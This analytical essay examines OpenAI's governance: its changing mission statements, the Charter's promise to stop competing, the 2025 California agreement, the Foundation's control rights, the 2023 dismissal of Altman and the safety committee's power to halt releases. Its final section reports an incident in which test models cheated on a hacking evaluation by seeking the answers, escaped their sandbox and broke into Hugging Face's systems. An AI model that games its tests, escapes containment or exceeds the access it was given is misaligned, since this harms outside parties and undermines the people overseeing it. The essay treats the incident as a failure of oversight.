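In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the newsletter Obsolete published a letter from OpenAI defending its record to the attorney general. Obsolete contrasted the letter's combative tone with an email in which OpenAI's representatives offered members of the coalition opposing the company a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". By then OpenAI had told the tax authority that it made no documents public unless the law required it.

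Litigation has given the public sworn testimony, such as Kolter's about the safety committee. Testimony can reveal more than a bylaw because it concerns what people did. But the parties to a lawsuit choose questions that suit their case, and the public has to wait for someone with the money and legal standing to sue.

OpenAI has also voluntarily published some information, including a web page on its structure. The page helps newcomers, but a company's summary is a poor substitute for the rules themselves because the company decides what to leave out.

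Of the three items WIRED requested, the conflict-of-interest policy has remained the least public. In its return for 2024, OpenAI reported that directors must disclose potential conflicts and complete a form every year, and that the audit committee oversees the policy. The details were still private when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's disclosures in September 2026, nearly three years after WIRED's request.

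## What makes a commitment binding: mission statements, the Charter and the corporate certificate

Whether OpenAI broke its word on line 19 depended partly on what kind of statement it had made there. The same question applies to its broader statements about safety, profit and the public good, which appear in blog posts, tax returns, a charter, two corporate certificates and agreements with two states. Many of these statements use nearly the same words, but some bind OpenAI more than others.

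### Four kinds of statement

A description of how things are can be false, but it can't be broken the way a commitment can. For example, OpenAI was describing its related organisations when it wrote, in its return for 2024, that each is "legally bound" to pursue its mission.

A statement of intent reports what someone currently plans to do, and if the plan was sincere, they can change their mind without breaking their word. Someone who makes a public promise gives up that freedom. If they break the promise, others can fairly complain but may have no way to make them keep it. A legal obligation exists only if someone can ask a court or an official to enforce it.

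One document can contain several kinds of statement. In its Charter, a set of principles from 2018, OpenAI wrote that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain" (a description), that it will "strive to lead" in certain areas (an intent), and that it will under some conditions "commit to stop competing" (a promise). It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but a web page can't create a fiduciary duty. That duty comes from Delaware law, and under the California agreement the Foundation's directors owe it to the public.

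### Who can change each text, and who can act on it

How binding a text is depends on who can change it and who can act if OpenAI ignores it. The table compares OpenAI's main texts on both points, from least to most binding.

| Text | Who can change it | Who can act if OpenAI ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Web posts | OpenAI, at any time | Usually nobody |
| Mission line on Form 990 | OpenAI, in each new return | The IRS, within limits |
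| OpenAI Charter | Apparently OpenAI alone | Since October 2025, perhaps the two attorneys general |
| The Foundation's certificate | The Foundation's directors, who are also its only members | The attorneys general |
| OpenAI Group's certificate | OpenAI Group, but changes to the mission need the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California | The Foundation and other stockholders; the attorneys general, through the Foundation |
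| The 2025 agreement with California | OpenAI and the attorney general, only together | The attorney general, in a San Francisco court |

The word "charter" causes some confusion because lawyers often use it for a certificate of incorporation, as the California agreement does in one clause. The OpenAI Charter is a different document, which OpenAI has never filed as its certificate.

Paragraph 3 of the agreement with the California Attorney General requires OpenAI Group's mission to be identical to the Foundation's, and the Foundation's mission to remain as its certificate stated it "as of the Recapitalization". This wording refers to the mission on the day the restructuring closed, but the mission can still be changed later. The Foundation's approval is a weak check on such changes because nearly the same people sit on both boards. The notice to California is a better check because it gives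 the state three weeks to object or go to court, although the agreement gives the attorney general no veto.

No clause requires notice to California before the Foundation changes its own mission. But if OpenAI Group's mission must stay identical to the Foundation's, OpenAI Group would have to change its mission too, and that would require notice.

### How the mission line changed

Form 990 includes a line for a charity to "briefly describe" its mission or most significant activities. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's answers for each year from 2016 to 2024 and found six versions.

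| Tax years | What OpenAI said it was trying to do | What it said about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018–19 | The same | The same | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same | Yes |
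| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–23 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same as in 2021, plus the word "safely" | Yes |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Nothing | No |

In 2018, OpenAI deleted a passage about building AI as part of a larger community, in which it had said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The table doesn't show this change. OpenAI also retreated from openness in its Charter that year, saying it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its research.

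Most of the attention went to the 2024 version of OpenAI's mission statement, which does not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every earlier filing had included the word "safely". The wordings reprinted in the article show that OpenAI added the word only in its return for 2022. Earlier versions did mention "safe" AI technology, however, so the 2024 version still removed a reference to safety that had been there from the start.

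### What the loss of "safely" means

Ebrahim takes the new wording as a clear sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above product safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He points out that the change coincided with the restructuring and that OpenAI also deleted its commitment to being unconstrained by financial return. He also cites a report that the company had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

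OpenAI's corporate certificate, not its tax return, sets the charity's purpose, and the wording that looked new on the return in November 2025 was already in the certificate. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), published that April, quotes the certificate's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", a phrase that has also been in the Charter since 2018. Altman signed the return less than three weeks after the restructuring closed, so the timing is consistent with a link between the two, but the change replaced OpenAI's own looser description with the official one.

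The rest of the return supports this. OpenAI reported only its new name when asked about changes to its governing documents. It also still described the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity" when explaining why it had set up the Safety and Security Committee. If OpenAI had been trying to remove safety from its mission, it would probably have removed that phrase too.

OpenAI chose to leave safety out of its official mission wording after including it in one form or another for eight years. This is some evidence about its priorities, though weak. Willison notes that the IRS can use the mission line to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", which makes too little of the change.

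OpenAI's other deletion, of the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", is more significant because it reflects a change in the company's legal position. According to Not For Private Gain, the operating agreement of OpenAI's business used to put the charitable mission above everything else. The mission now has that priority only on safety and security.

Ebrahim also makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on the tax form. Neither the Foundation's mission nor the Group's explicitly mentions safety, so he expects it to be hard to hold either board accountable for it. This has some force, because someone who accused the directors of neglecting safety would first have to argue that AGI can't benefit all of humanity unless it is safe. That isn't difficult to argue, and the Delaware Department of Justice already describes the mission as including the technology's "safe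 development and distribution". But a board accused of releasing a model too early could reply that the release benefited humanity. An explicit duty of safety in the certificate would make that reply harder.

Ebrahim wonders whether Bonta knew about the deletion. Bonta's office concluded its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Altman signed the tax return, and the agreement defined the mission by reference to the certificate. OpenAI's later wording on the return therefore couldn't change what California had agreed to. To change the mission, OpenAI would have to amend a certificate, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its stated public benefit after 2021.

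### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI gave as its reason a concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. The details would depend on "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

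The promise follows from how the Charter defines success. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others bring about safe and beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

Suppose OpenAI's leaders believed that Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. They would still have to decide that Anthropic's values and safety practices were good enough, and that it would get there first. If they thought OpenAI was equally close, the condition wouldn't apply. If the condition were met, the two companies would have to agree on terms, which Anthropic might refuse, and an agreement between rivals to stop competing could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI makes all the judgments on its side and doesn't have to disclose them.

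Altman has said that AGI will "probably" arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, the Charter's two-year window opens by the start of 2027 for whichever company is leading.

OpenAI used to present the promise as part of its structure, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions it alongside the cap on investors' returns as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. The promise also had some contractual support. OpenAI announced in 2019 that all investors and employees signed agreements that its obligation to the Charter "always comes first", even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. Such agreements would have made it difficult for an investor to object if OpenAI stepped aside, but they wouldn't have let a member of the public demand that it do so.

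OpenAI didn't mention the Charter in its restructuring proposal of December 2024, and Not For Private Gain still listed the promise's future as unknown in May 2025. That October, the attorneys general settled at least that the Charter would stay.

### Whether OpenAI must act on the Charter

Paragraph 4 of the California agreement is a single sentence. OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, which describes "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". (PBC stands for public benefit corporation, meaning OpenAI Group.)

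On a narrow reading, OpenAI Group only has to keep the Charter online, and the rest of the sentence describes the document. Paragraph 6 supports this reading because it explicitly requires action: the Foundation's board "shall cause" the charity to carry out its purpose in accordance with its certificate. The drafters could have used similar language for the Charter but didn't.

On a broader reading, "will use" is itself a commitment. It is in a list of representations that the California Attorney General expected OpenAI to implement and relied on when he agreed not to object. If OpenAI Group published principles it did not intend to use, the representation would be false. Delaware's announcement supports this reading. According to the state's Department of Justice, Jennings secured a commitment that OpenAI Group would be "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out the mission.

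The broader reading seems better to me as a matter of purpose, but this is a judgment about a sentence no court has interpreted.

Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". This suggests that OpenAI agreed to more than keeping the Charter on its website, where it had been since 2018.

Even so, a duty to use the Charter's principles doesn't necessarily require OpenAI to stop competing with a particular rival. A court would have trouble enforcing the Charter's promise to do so, because every condition depends on OpenAI's own judgment. Not For Private Gain welcomes the Charter's survival as a renewed commitment, but concludes that the promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the company's certificate, which it isn't.

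The Charter also gives OpenAI an argument for continuing to compete, because one of its principles is that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The company's lawyers quoted this principle to California in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), where they argued that OpenAI had to keep up with better-funded rivals but didn't mention the promise to step aside.

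The Foundation's certificate may matter more here than the Charter. The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, which is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it. If they concluded that helping a safer rival would serve that mission best, they would have a legal reason to do so even without the Charter. The Charter would still be useful as evidence that OpenAI had long understood its mission this way.

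### The principles of 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on OpenAI's website on 26 April, sets out five principles for the company's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They don't include OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a rival and help it finish first. In the nearest passage, Altman only predicts that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

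The two documents also propose different remedies for a dangerous race. The Charter calls for one competitor to give way. Altman wrote on his personal blog that same month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. A company that believes this has less reason to step aside, because doing so for one rival would concentrate power further.

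Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded competitor. That may correctly describe the company's thinking, but Altman's new post didn't formally cancel the old promise. It didn't mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in full in June. A post by the chief executive also couldn't release OpenAI Group from its agreement with California.

If the new principles have replaced the Charter in practice, OpenAI Group is no longer using the principles it told California it would use. If they only supplement it, the Charter's most demanding principle, the promise to stop competing, still stands, and OpenAI could easily confirm that. Altman promised in the same post to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but didn't explain what had become of the promise to stop competing.

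### What California requires OpenAI to publish

Only two of the California agreement's 28 numbered paragraphs require OpenAI to publish anything. Paragraph 4 requires it to publish the Charter, and paragraph 17 requires a public report at least once a year on progress toward the mission. The Charter had already been public for seven years, so paragraph 4 only made it harder to take down.

Most of the other information goes to the attorney general. His office receives advance notice of major changes and the contract on the safety committee's approval right, and it meets regularly with directors and senior managers. Under paragraph 16, OpenAI must have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies, but it doesn't have to publish them.

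The agreement therefore didn't restore the access to governing documents that OpenAI had once offered on its tax returns. Paragraph 25 rules out any terms beyond those in the text, so no one can argue that the parties had an unwritten understanding about access. Three weeks later, OpenAI told the IRS that it made no documents public "except as required by law", which was consistent with what it had agreed with California.

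## What control means: appointing and removing directors

California's agreement with OpenAI has few publication requirements, but it goes into detail about who controls OpenAI Group. Formal control is the legal power to choose a company's directors and veto certain changes, while effective control is the ability to use that power and have the result stand. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had about as much formal control as a board can have, but when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, he returned to the job five days later.

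### What Class N stock gives the Foundation

The Foundation's formal control comes from its Class N stock. Under paragraph 2 of the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds these shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares. Paragraph 7 lists six actions that OpenAI Group can't take without the Foundation's prior written approval.

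| Action that needs approval | What the Foundation can prevent |
|---|---|
| Amending the Group's corporate governance guidelines | The Group's board loosening its own working rules |
| Amending the article of the certificate that states the mission | The business dropping or diluting its public purpose |
| Selling the company or its material assets, or agreeing to | Someone buying the business without the charity's consent |
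| Issuing more Class N stock | Another holder sharing the power to appoint directors |
| Creating or issuing other stock that votes on electing directors, apart from some Class B stock | A new class of stock gaining the same power |
| Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock | The Group weakening the Foundation's rights by amendment |

The exception for Class B stock is puzzling because OpenAI would need it only if Class B shares carried some kind of vote on electing directors, which is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's sole power to appoint them. The exception may just be a lawyer's precaution. The agreement leaves the details to "definitive documents".

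These approval rights, which Not For Private Gain describes as robust, protect the company's structure but don't cover how managers run it. OpenAI Group can set a budget, sign a contract or lobby a government without asking the Foundation, unless the decision raises a safety or security issue. If the Foundation dislikes such a decision, its main remedy is to change the directors.

The same seems to be true of the choice of chief executive. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. Bylaws from October 2025 instead require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to vote for his dismissal, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. This account comes from a short newsletter item on the court papers, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*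 (2026), so the exact rule may be more complicated.

If Schizer is right, a Foundation board that wanted a new chief executive would have to persuade the Group's directors or replace them with people willing to act. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that this extra step matters a lot when events move fast. He would have liked the Foundation to be able to appoint and dismiss the chief executive directly.

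The two-thirds rule alone would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted for it. The rule would matter more on a larger, divided board. With eight non-employee directors, six would have to agree to dismiss a chief executive, so three could block a dismissal that the other five wanted.

### Who else can remove a director

Paragraph 2 describes the power to appoint directors as "sole", but not the power to remove them, because the certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in twelve months. Transformer described both powers as sole, an easy mistake because officials usually mention them together.

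The other stockholders would find it hard to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director whom the Foundation supported. If votes follow the stakes that OpenAI announced in October 2025, they hold 74% of the votes, and about 90% of those would have to go to removal. They would need Microsoft's support, because without its 27% the rest hold only 47%. Removal becomes easier as the Foundation's stake shrinks. If the stake fell to 20%, removal would take about 83% of the other stockholders' votes.

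If stockholders removed a director, they couldn't choose the replacement, because only the Foundation can appoint directors. But Not For Private Gain warns that they could use the rule against directors who seem too focused on the mission. On a board of nine, they could remove three a year. The possibility of removal might influence a director who wants to stay, even without a vote.

The power to appoint directors can also protect a company's leaders from its investors. According to Not For Private Gain, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid. Musk was trying to buy OpenAI at the time. The newspaper added that companies commonly use these powers to "entrench the power of founders". If most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the business, Class N stock would strengthen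 them against Microsoft and other large stockholders but do little for the mission.

### The dismissal of November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company that employees and investors owned, according to a corporate structure map that Fortune (2023) reviewed. Investors had a share of the profits but little influence. A majority of the nonprofit's board could add or remove directors under the 2016 bylaws, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. If that rule still applied in 2023, four of the six directors could add or remove a director.

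On 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said publicly that Altman had lacked candour. One investor told Fortune that the board had given investors no warning.

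By the following Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign, according to a second Fortune (2023) article. Many threatened to leave. On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Fortune (2024) noted that D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat. Bret Taylor, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him on the new board.

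Accounts differ on who forced the reversal. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, attributes it to pressure from Microsoft, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* mentions the employees' protest. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, but OpenAI could hardly operate without its engineers or Microsoft, then the exclusive provider of its computing power. The directors could have refused to resign, but they might then have controlled a company with few staff left.

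Microsoft would probably have less leverage in a similar dispute now. In January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that OpenAI could build its own computing capacity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. But OpenAI has since made commitments to other suppliers, which Altman put at $1.4 trillion over several years. A board that dismissed him today would have to reassure these suppliers and the investors who fund the payments. Engineers could also still leave, since nothing in the 2025 agreements prevents it.

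### What the directors had not been told

A board can't control decisions it doesn't know about. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Toner testified that OpenAI's directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she gave this as an example of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

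Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence alone might not count for much, but on this point it agrees with Toner's.

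Jurors also watched a recording of a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman. The director was concerned that Altman's pattern of deception had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

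The trial didn't settle whether these witnesses were right about Altman. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). Still, several people who worked with Altman in different roles gave similar accounts, most of them under oath. Whatever the reason, the board probably knew less than it needed to.

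The California agreement deals with part of this problem. Zico Kolter, who observes the Group's board meetings as chair of the safety committee, must receive the information that the Group's directors regularly get and any other safety information they are given. The former directors say managers launched ChatGPT without telling them, and these rights wouldn't help if managers didn't tell the Group's board about a launch either.

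### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of roughly 400 words on the findings.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that the directors were free to dismiss him or keep him, as boards that have lost confidence in a chief executive usually are. Fortune (2024) took the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him, which is a stronger claim than WilmerHale made.

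WilmerHale attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust. It found that the directors had not acted out of worry about product safety, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or its statements to investors and customers. Many accounts still give safety as a reason, including Verfassungsblog's. WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting on a short timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the decision to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

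The summary leaves out what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately described its reasons, but this establishes only that the directors believed Altman had been less than candid with them. Whether he had been was the main question, and the public got no answer until former directors began to give their own accounts.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep the interviews confidential, but it could have described the disputed events without naming witnesses. Its new directors also had an interest in the outcome, because they had their seats only after the old board had backed down. They used the announcement to declare full confidence in Altman and return him to the board. On the same day they added three other directors, adopted new governance guidelines and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy. A fuller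 account would have helped outsiders judge whether these changes addressed what had gone wrong.

### Whether the Foundation's control is illusory

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves the interests of the company behind it. He told the Associated Press that the nonprofit might technically remain in control, but called that control "illusory" because he saw "no evidence" that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values.

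This argument assumes that a nonprofit with effective control would have openly overruled the business by now. It might not have, because a board can get its way in private, and managers may drop a plan they expect the board to reject. "No evidence" was also too strong, since the board did overrule the business in November 2023. But that decision lasted less than a week, which supports Weissman's conclusion better than the lack of other examples does.

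The restructuring also supports his view. OpenAI's nonprofit board formally controlled the company in December 2024, when the company proposed to end that control. The board changed course only after two attorneys general intervened. Mowshowitz adds that the board approved the final deal unanimously, although it gave the nonprofit less power than before. If the directors had been determined to protect the charity's control, at least one might have dissented.

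OpenAI replies that the nonprofit has kept control throughout. In May 2025 it described itself as a nonprofit that "oversees and controls the for-profit" and promised, "That will not change." In a letter to California the same month, the company said the board had made this choice "after serious deliberation" (OpenAI, 2025). Taylor repeated in October that the nonprofit "remains in control".

The attorneys general pointed to specific powers, including the power to appoint and remove directors and to stop the release of a model. They also promised to supervise. Bonta said he would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Most of this concerns formal control, which Weissman had already conceded. The supervision adds to that control, because directors now know that two states are monitoring whether they let the business ignore the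 mission.

The best evidence against Weissman's remark came seven months later, when Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice requested a delay to a model's release. This suggests that the Foundation has some effective control over safety, where it can veto a particular decision. It is much weaker evidence that the Foundation can control who runs the company. As far as the public knows, the Foundation has never removed one of the Group's directors against the managers' wishes or refused one of the six approvals. If it did, its directors would mostly be overruling themselves, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. Transformer says these directors largely defer to Altman.

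Mowshowitz is harsh about the money the nonprofit gave up, but thinks its new control rights have "real teeth". He doubts they will last, because he expects constant pressure on the nonprofit to give up more unless Altman "genuinely wants to be controlled". I think the 2025 powers are untested rather than illusory. But the nonprofit's older powers were stronger, and they failed in their one serious test, when the board fired Altman in 2023 and he returned within days.

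### What a stock-market listing would change

When OpenAI disclosed its confidential filing in June 2026, it hadn't decided when to list and said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could work together, according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. OpenAI's window for listing has moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

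A listing wouldn't by itself cancel the Class N stock. If the new shares let their holders vote for directors, the Foundation would have to approve the shares in writing, unless the Class B exception applied.

Paragraph 7 doesn't clearly cover shares that can vote only on removing directors. The Group might therefore be able to sell many of these shares without the Foundation's approval, which would reduce the Foundation's ability to block a removal. The effect would also depend on whether OpenAI requires two-thirds of all shares or two-thirds of the votes cast. Small investors often don't vote, so removal would be harder under the first rule.

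The greater risk to Class N stock is that the Foundation agrees to weaken it. Banks or large investors might ask for this as a condition of a listing, for example by proposing that the special rights expire after some years. The Foundation's board would have to consent, and it would first have to give California 21 days' notice, as it must for a change to the mission. The notice must include all the material facts, or it doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.

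The notice requirement covers any change of control and any amendment that would take away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its other Class N rights. If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, that would presumably count as a change of control, although the agreement doesn't list it separately.

A listing could also make the Foundation more reluctant to use the powers it kept. It holds about $140 billion in equity, so it would lose about $14 billion on paper if the share price fell 10% after the dismissal of a popular chief executive. A dismissal could cause the same loss while the company is private, but private valuations change only occasionally. After a listing, the directors and the charities hoping for the Foundation's grants would see the loss within minutes.

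## The safety committee's power to stop a release

The OpenAI Foundation can hold back a dangerous model without dismissing anyone, because its Safety and Security Committee can tell OpenAI Group to delay or halt a release. Safety is the only area where the nonprofit kept a direct say in how the business runs. The California agreement describes the committee's power in some detail, but outsiders know much less about how the committee uses it. An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about whether the committee learns of serious problems in time.

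### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board created the safety committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman as members, so the chief executive would help review his own company's safety decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left in September, when the committee gained the authority to delay a launch. Kolter replaced Taylor as chair.

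According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also receive reports on models after their release and talk regularly with the safety and security teams. One of its first reviews was of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the board disagreed.

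### What the agreement gives the committee

Five paragraphs of the agreement with the California Attorney General cover safety oversight. Each depends on something that OpenAI hasn't published.

| Paragraph | What it provides | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission | Which issues OpenAI counts as safety and security |
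| 9 | The committee keeps its authority from September 2024 and gets a contractual right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security | The text of the mandate and of the contract |
| 10 | The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees | What the chair learns there |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | Which models it has held back, and why |
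| 13 | The Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge | What the committee has asked for and received |

Paragraph 8 bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" when they decide safety and security questions. Suppose that holding back a model for two months would cost OpenAI $1 billion. The directors can't count this as a loss to stockholders, but they might argue that the mission needs the money, or that a delay would help a less careful rival. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument to California in 2025, when they quoted the Charter on the need to stay at the cutting edge. Directors can therefore weigh commercial considerations as means to the mission, and it would be hard to prove that they had weighed them for any other reason.

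The rule reduces one problem with the overlapping boards. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are directors of both the Foundation and the Group, and the two roles have different duties on most matters, but both require them to put the mission first on safety. This helps only when OpenAI classifies a decision as a safety decision.

The approval right in paragraph 9 is harder to interpret. The paragraph refers to "model development and deployment", so the right probably covers training and testing as well as release. But an "effective" approval right could mean that the Group needs the committee's consent before it acts, or only that the committee has a chance to object. The contract presumably specifies which. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the relevant clauses, and that OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the right is still in place.

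Paragraph 11 gives the committee more power than OpenAI's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, does. Under that policy, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Under paragraph 11, the committee can hold back a model that has met this test, or one that never reached the High level. It might do so if the tests were rushed, or if the model behaved oddly in a way that no threshold measures.

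The Foundation's board could also shrink the committee's authority. Under the agreement, the board must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change, but it doesn't need his consent. Paragraph 13 has a similar weakness, because the board settles disputes over staff and resources. Kolter might have to persuade the Foundation's directors to overrule the company, and most of them also sit on the company's board.

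### The two delays

In November 2025 Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). He declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

He answered six months later, under oath in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, he reported no pushback from the company.

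Kolter's account is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers submit. Requests for data may be its most useful tool, because a model can't be released until the final review is finished, which gives managers who want to keep to a schedule a reason to answer quickly. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. The lack of pushback may show that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. There is no public case of the committee refusing a release that the company was determined to make.

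### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability by finding the answers. The most capable of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

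The committee could not have prevented the incident by halting a release, because there was no release to halt. Any power to prevent it would have come from the committee's broader authority over how OpenAI develops and tests models, which the unpublished documents define.

OpenAI had several chances to step in. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication between AI agents and unauthorised internet access in late May. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents then caused an outage in early July. The people who led the response didn't know how significant the earlier observations were, so they fixed the faults they had found and let the tests resume. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone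 had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own models had done it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), summarising the company's technical report, also says that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

Nothing public shows that the committee knew about any of this before the disclosure. Afterwards OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the committee, a phrase its spokesperson repeated to Fortune (2026). It also said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and would go through the completed review with it. But OpenAI's two long posts about its response, on 18 and 26 August, don't mention the committee. Outsiders don't know whether the committee asked for any change that managers hadn't already proposed.

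Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the recent incidents by 10 September, and OpenAI hadn't answered questions about his position, according to a short report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The public evidence about the incident doesn't support that rating. The rule covers only decisions made by directors, and there is no public sign that any director decided to resume the tests in July. As far as anyone outside knows, employees made that decision and the directors never heard about it. Former directors have similarly complained that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

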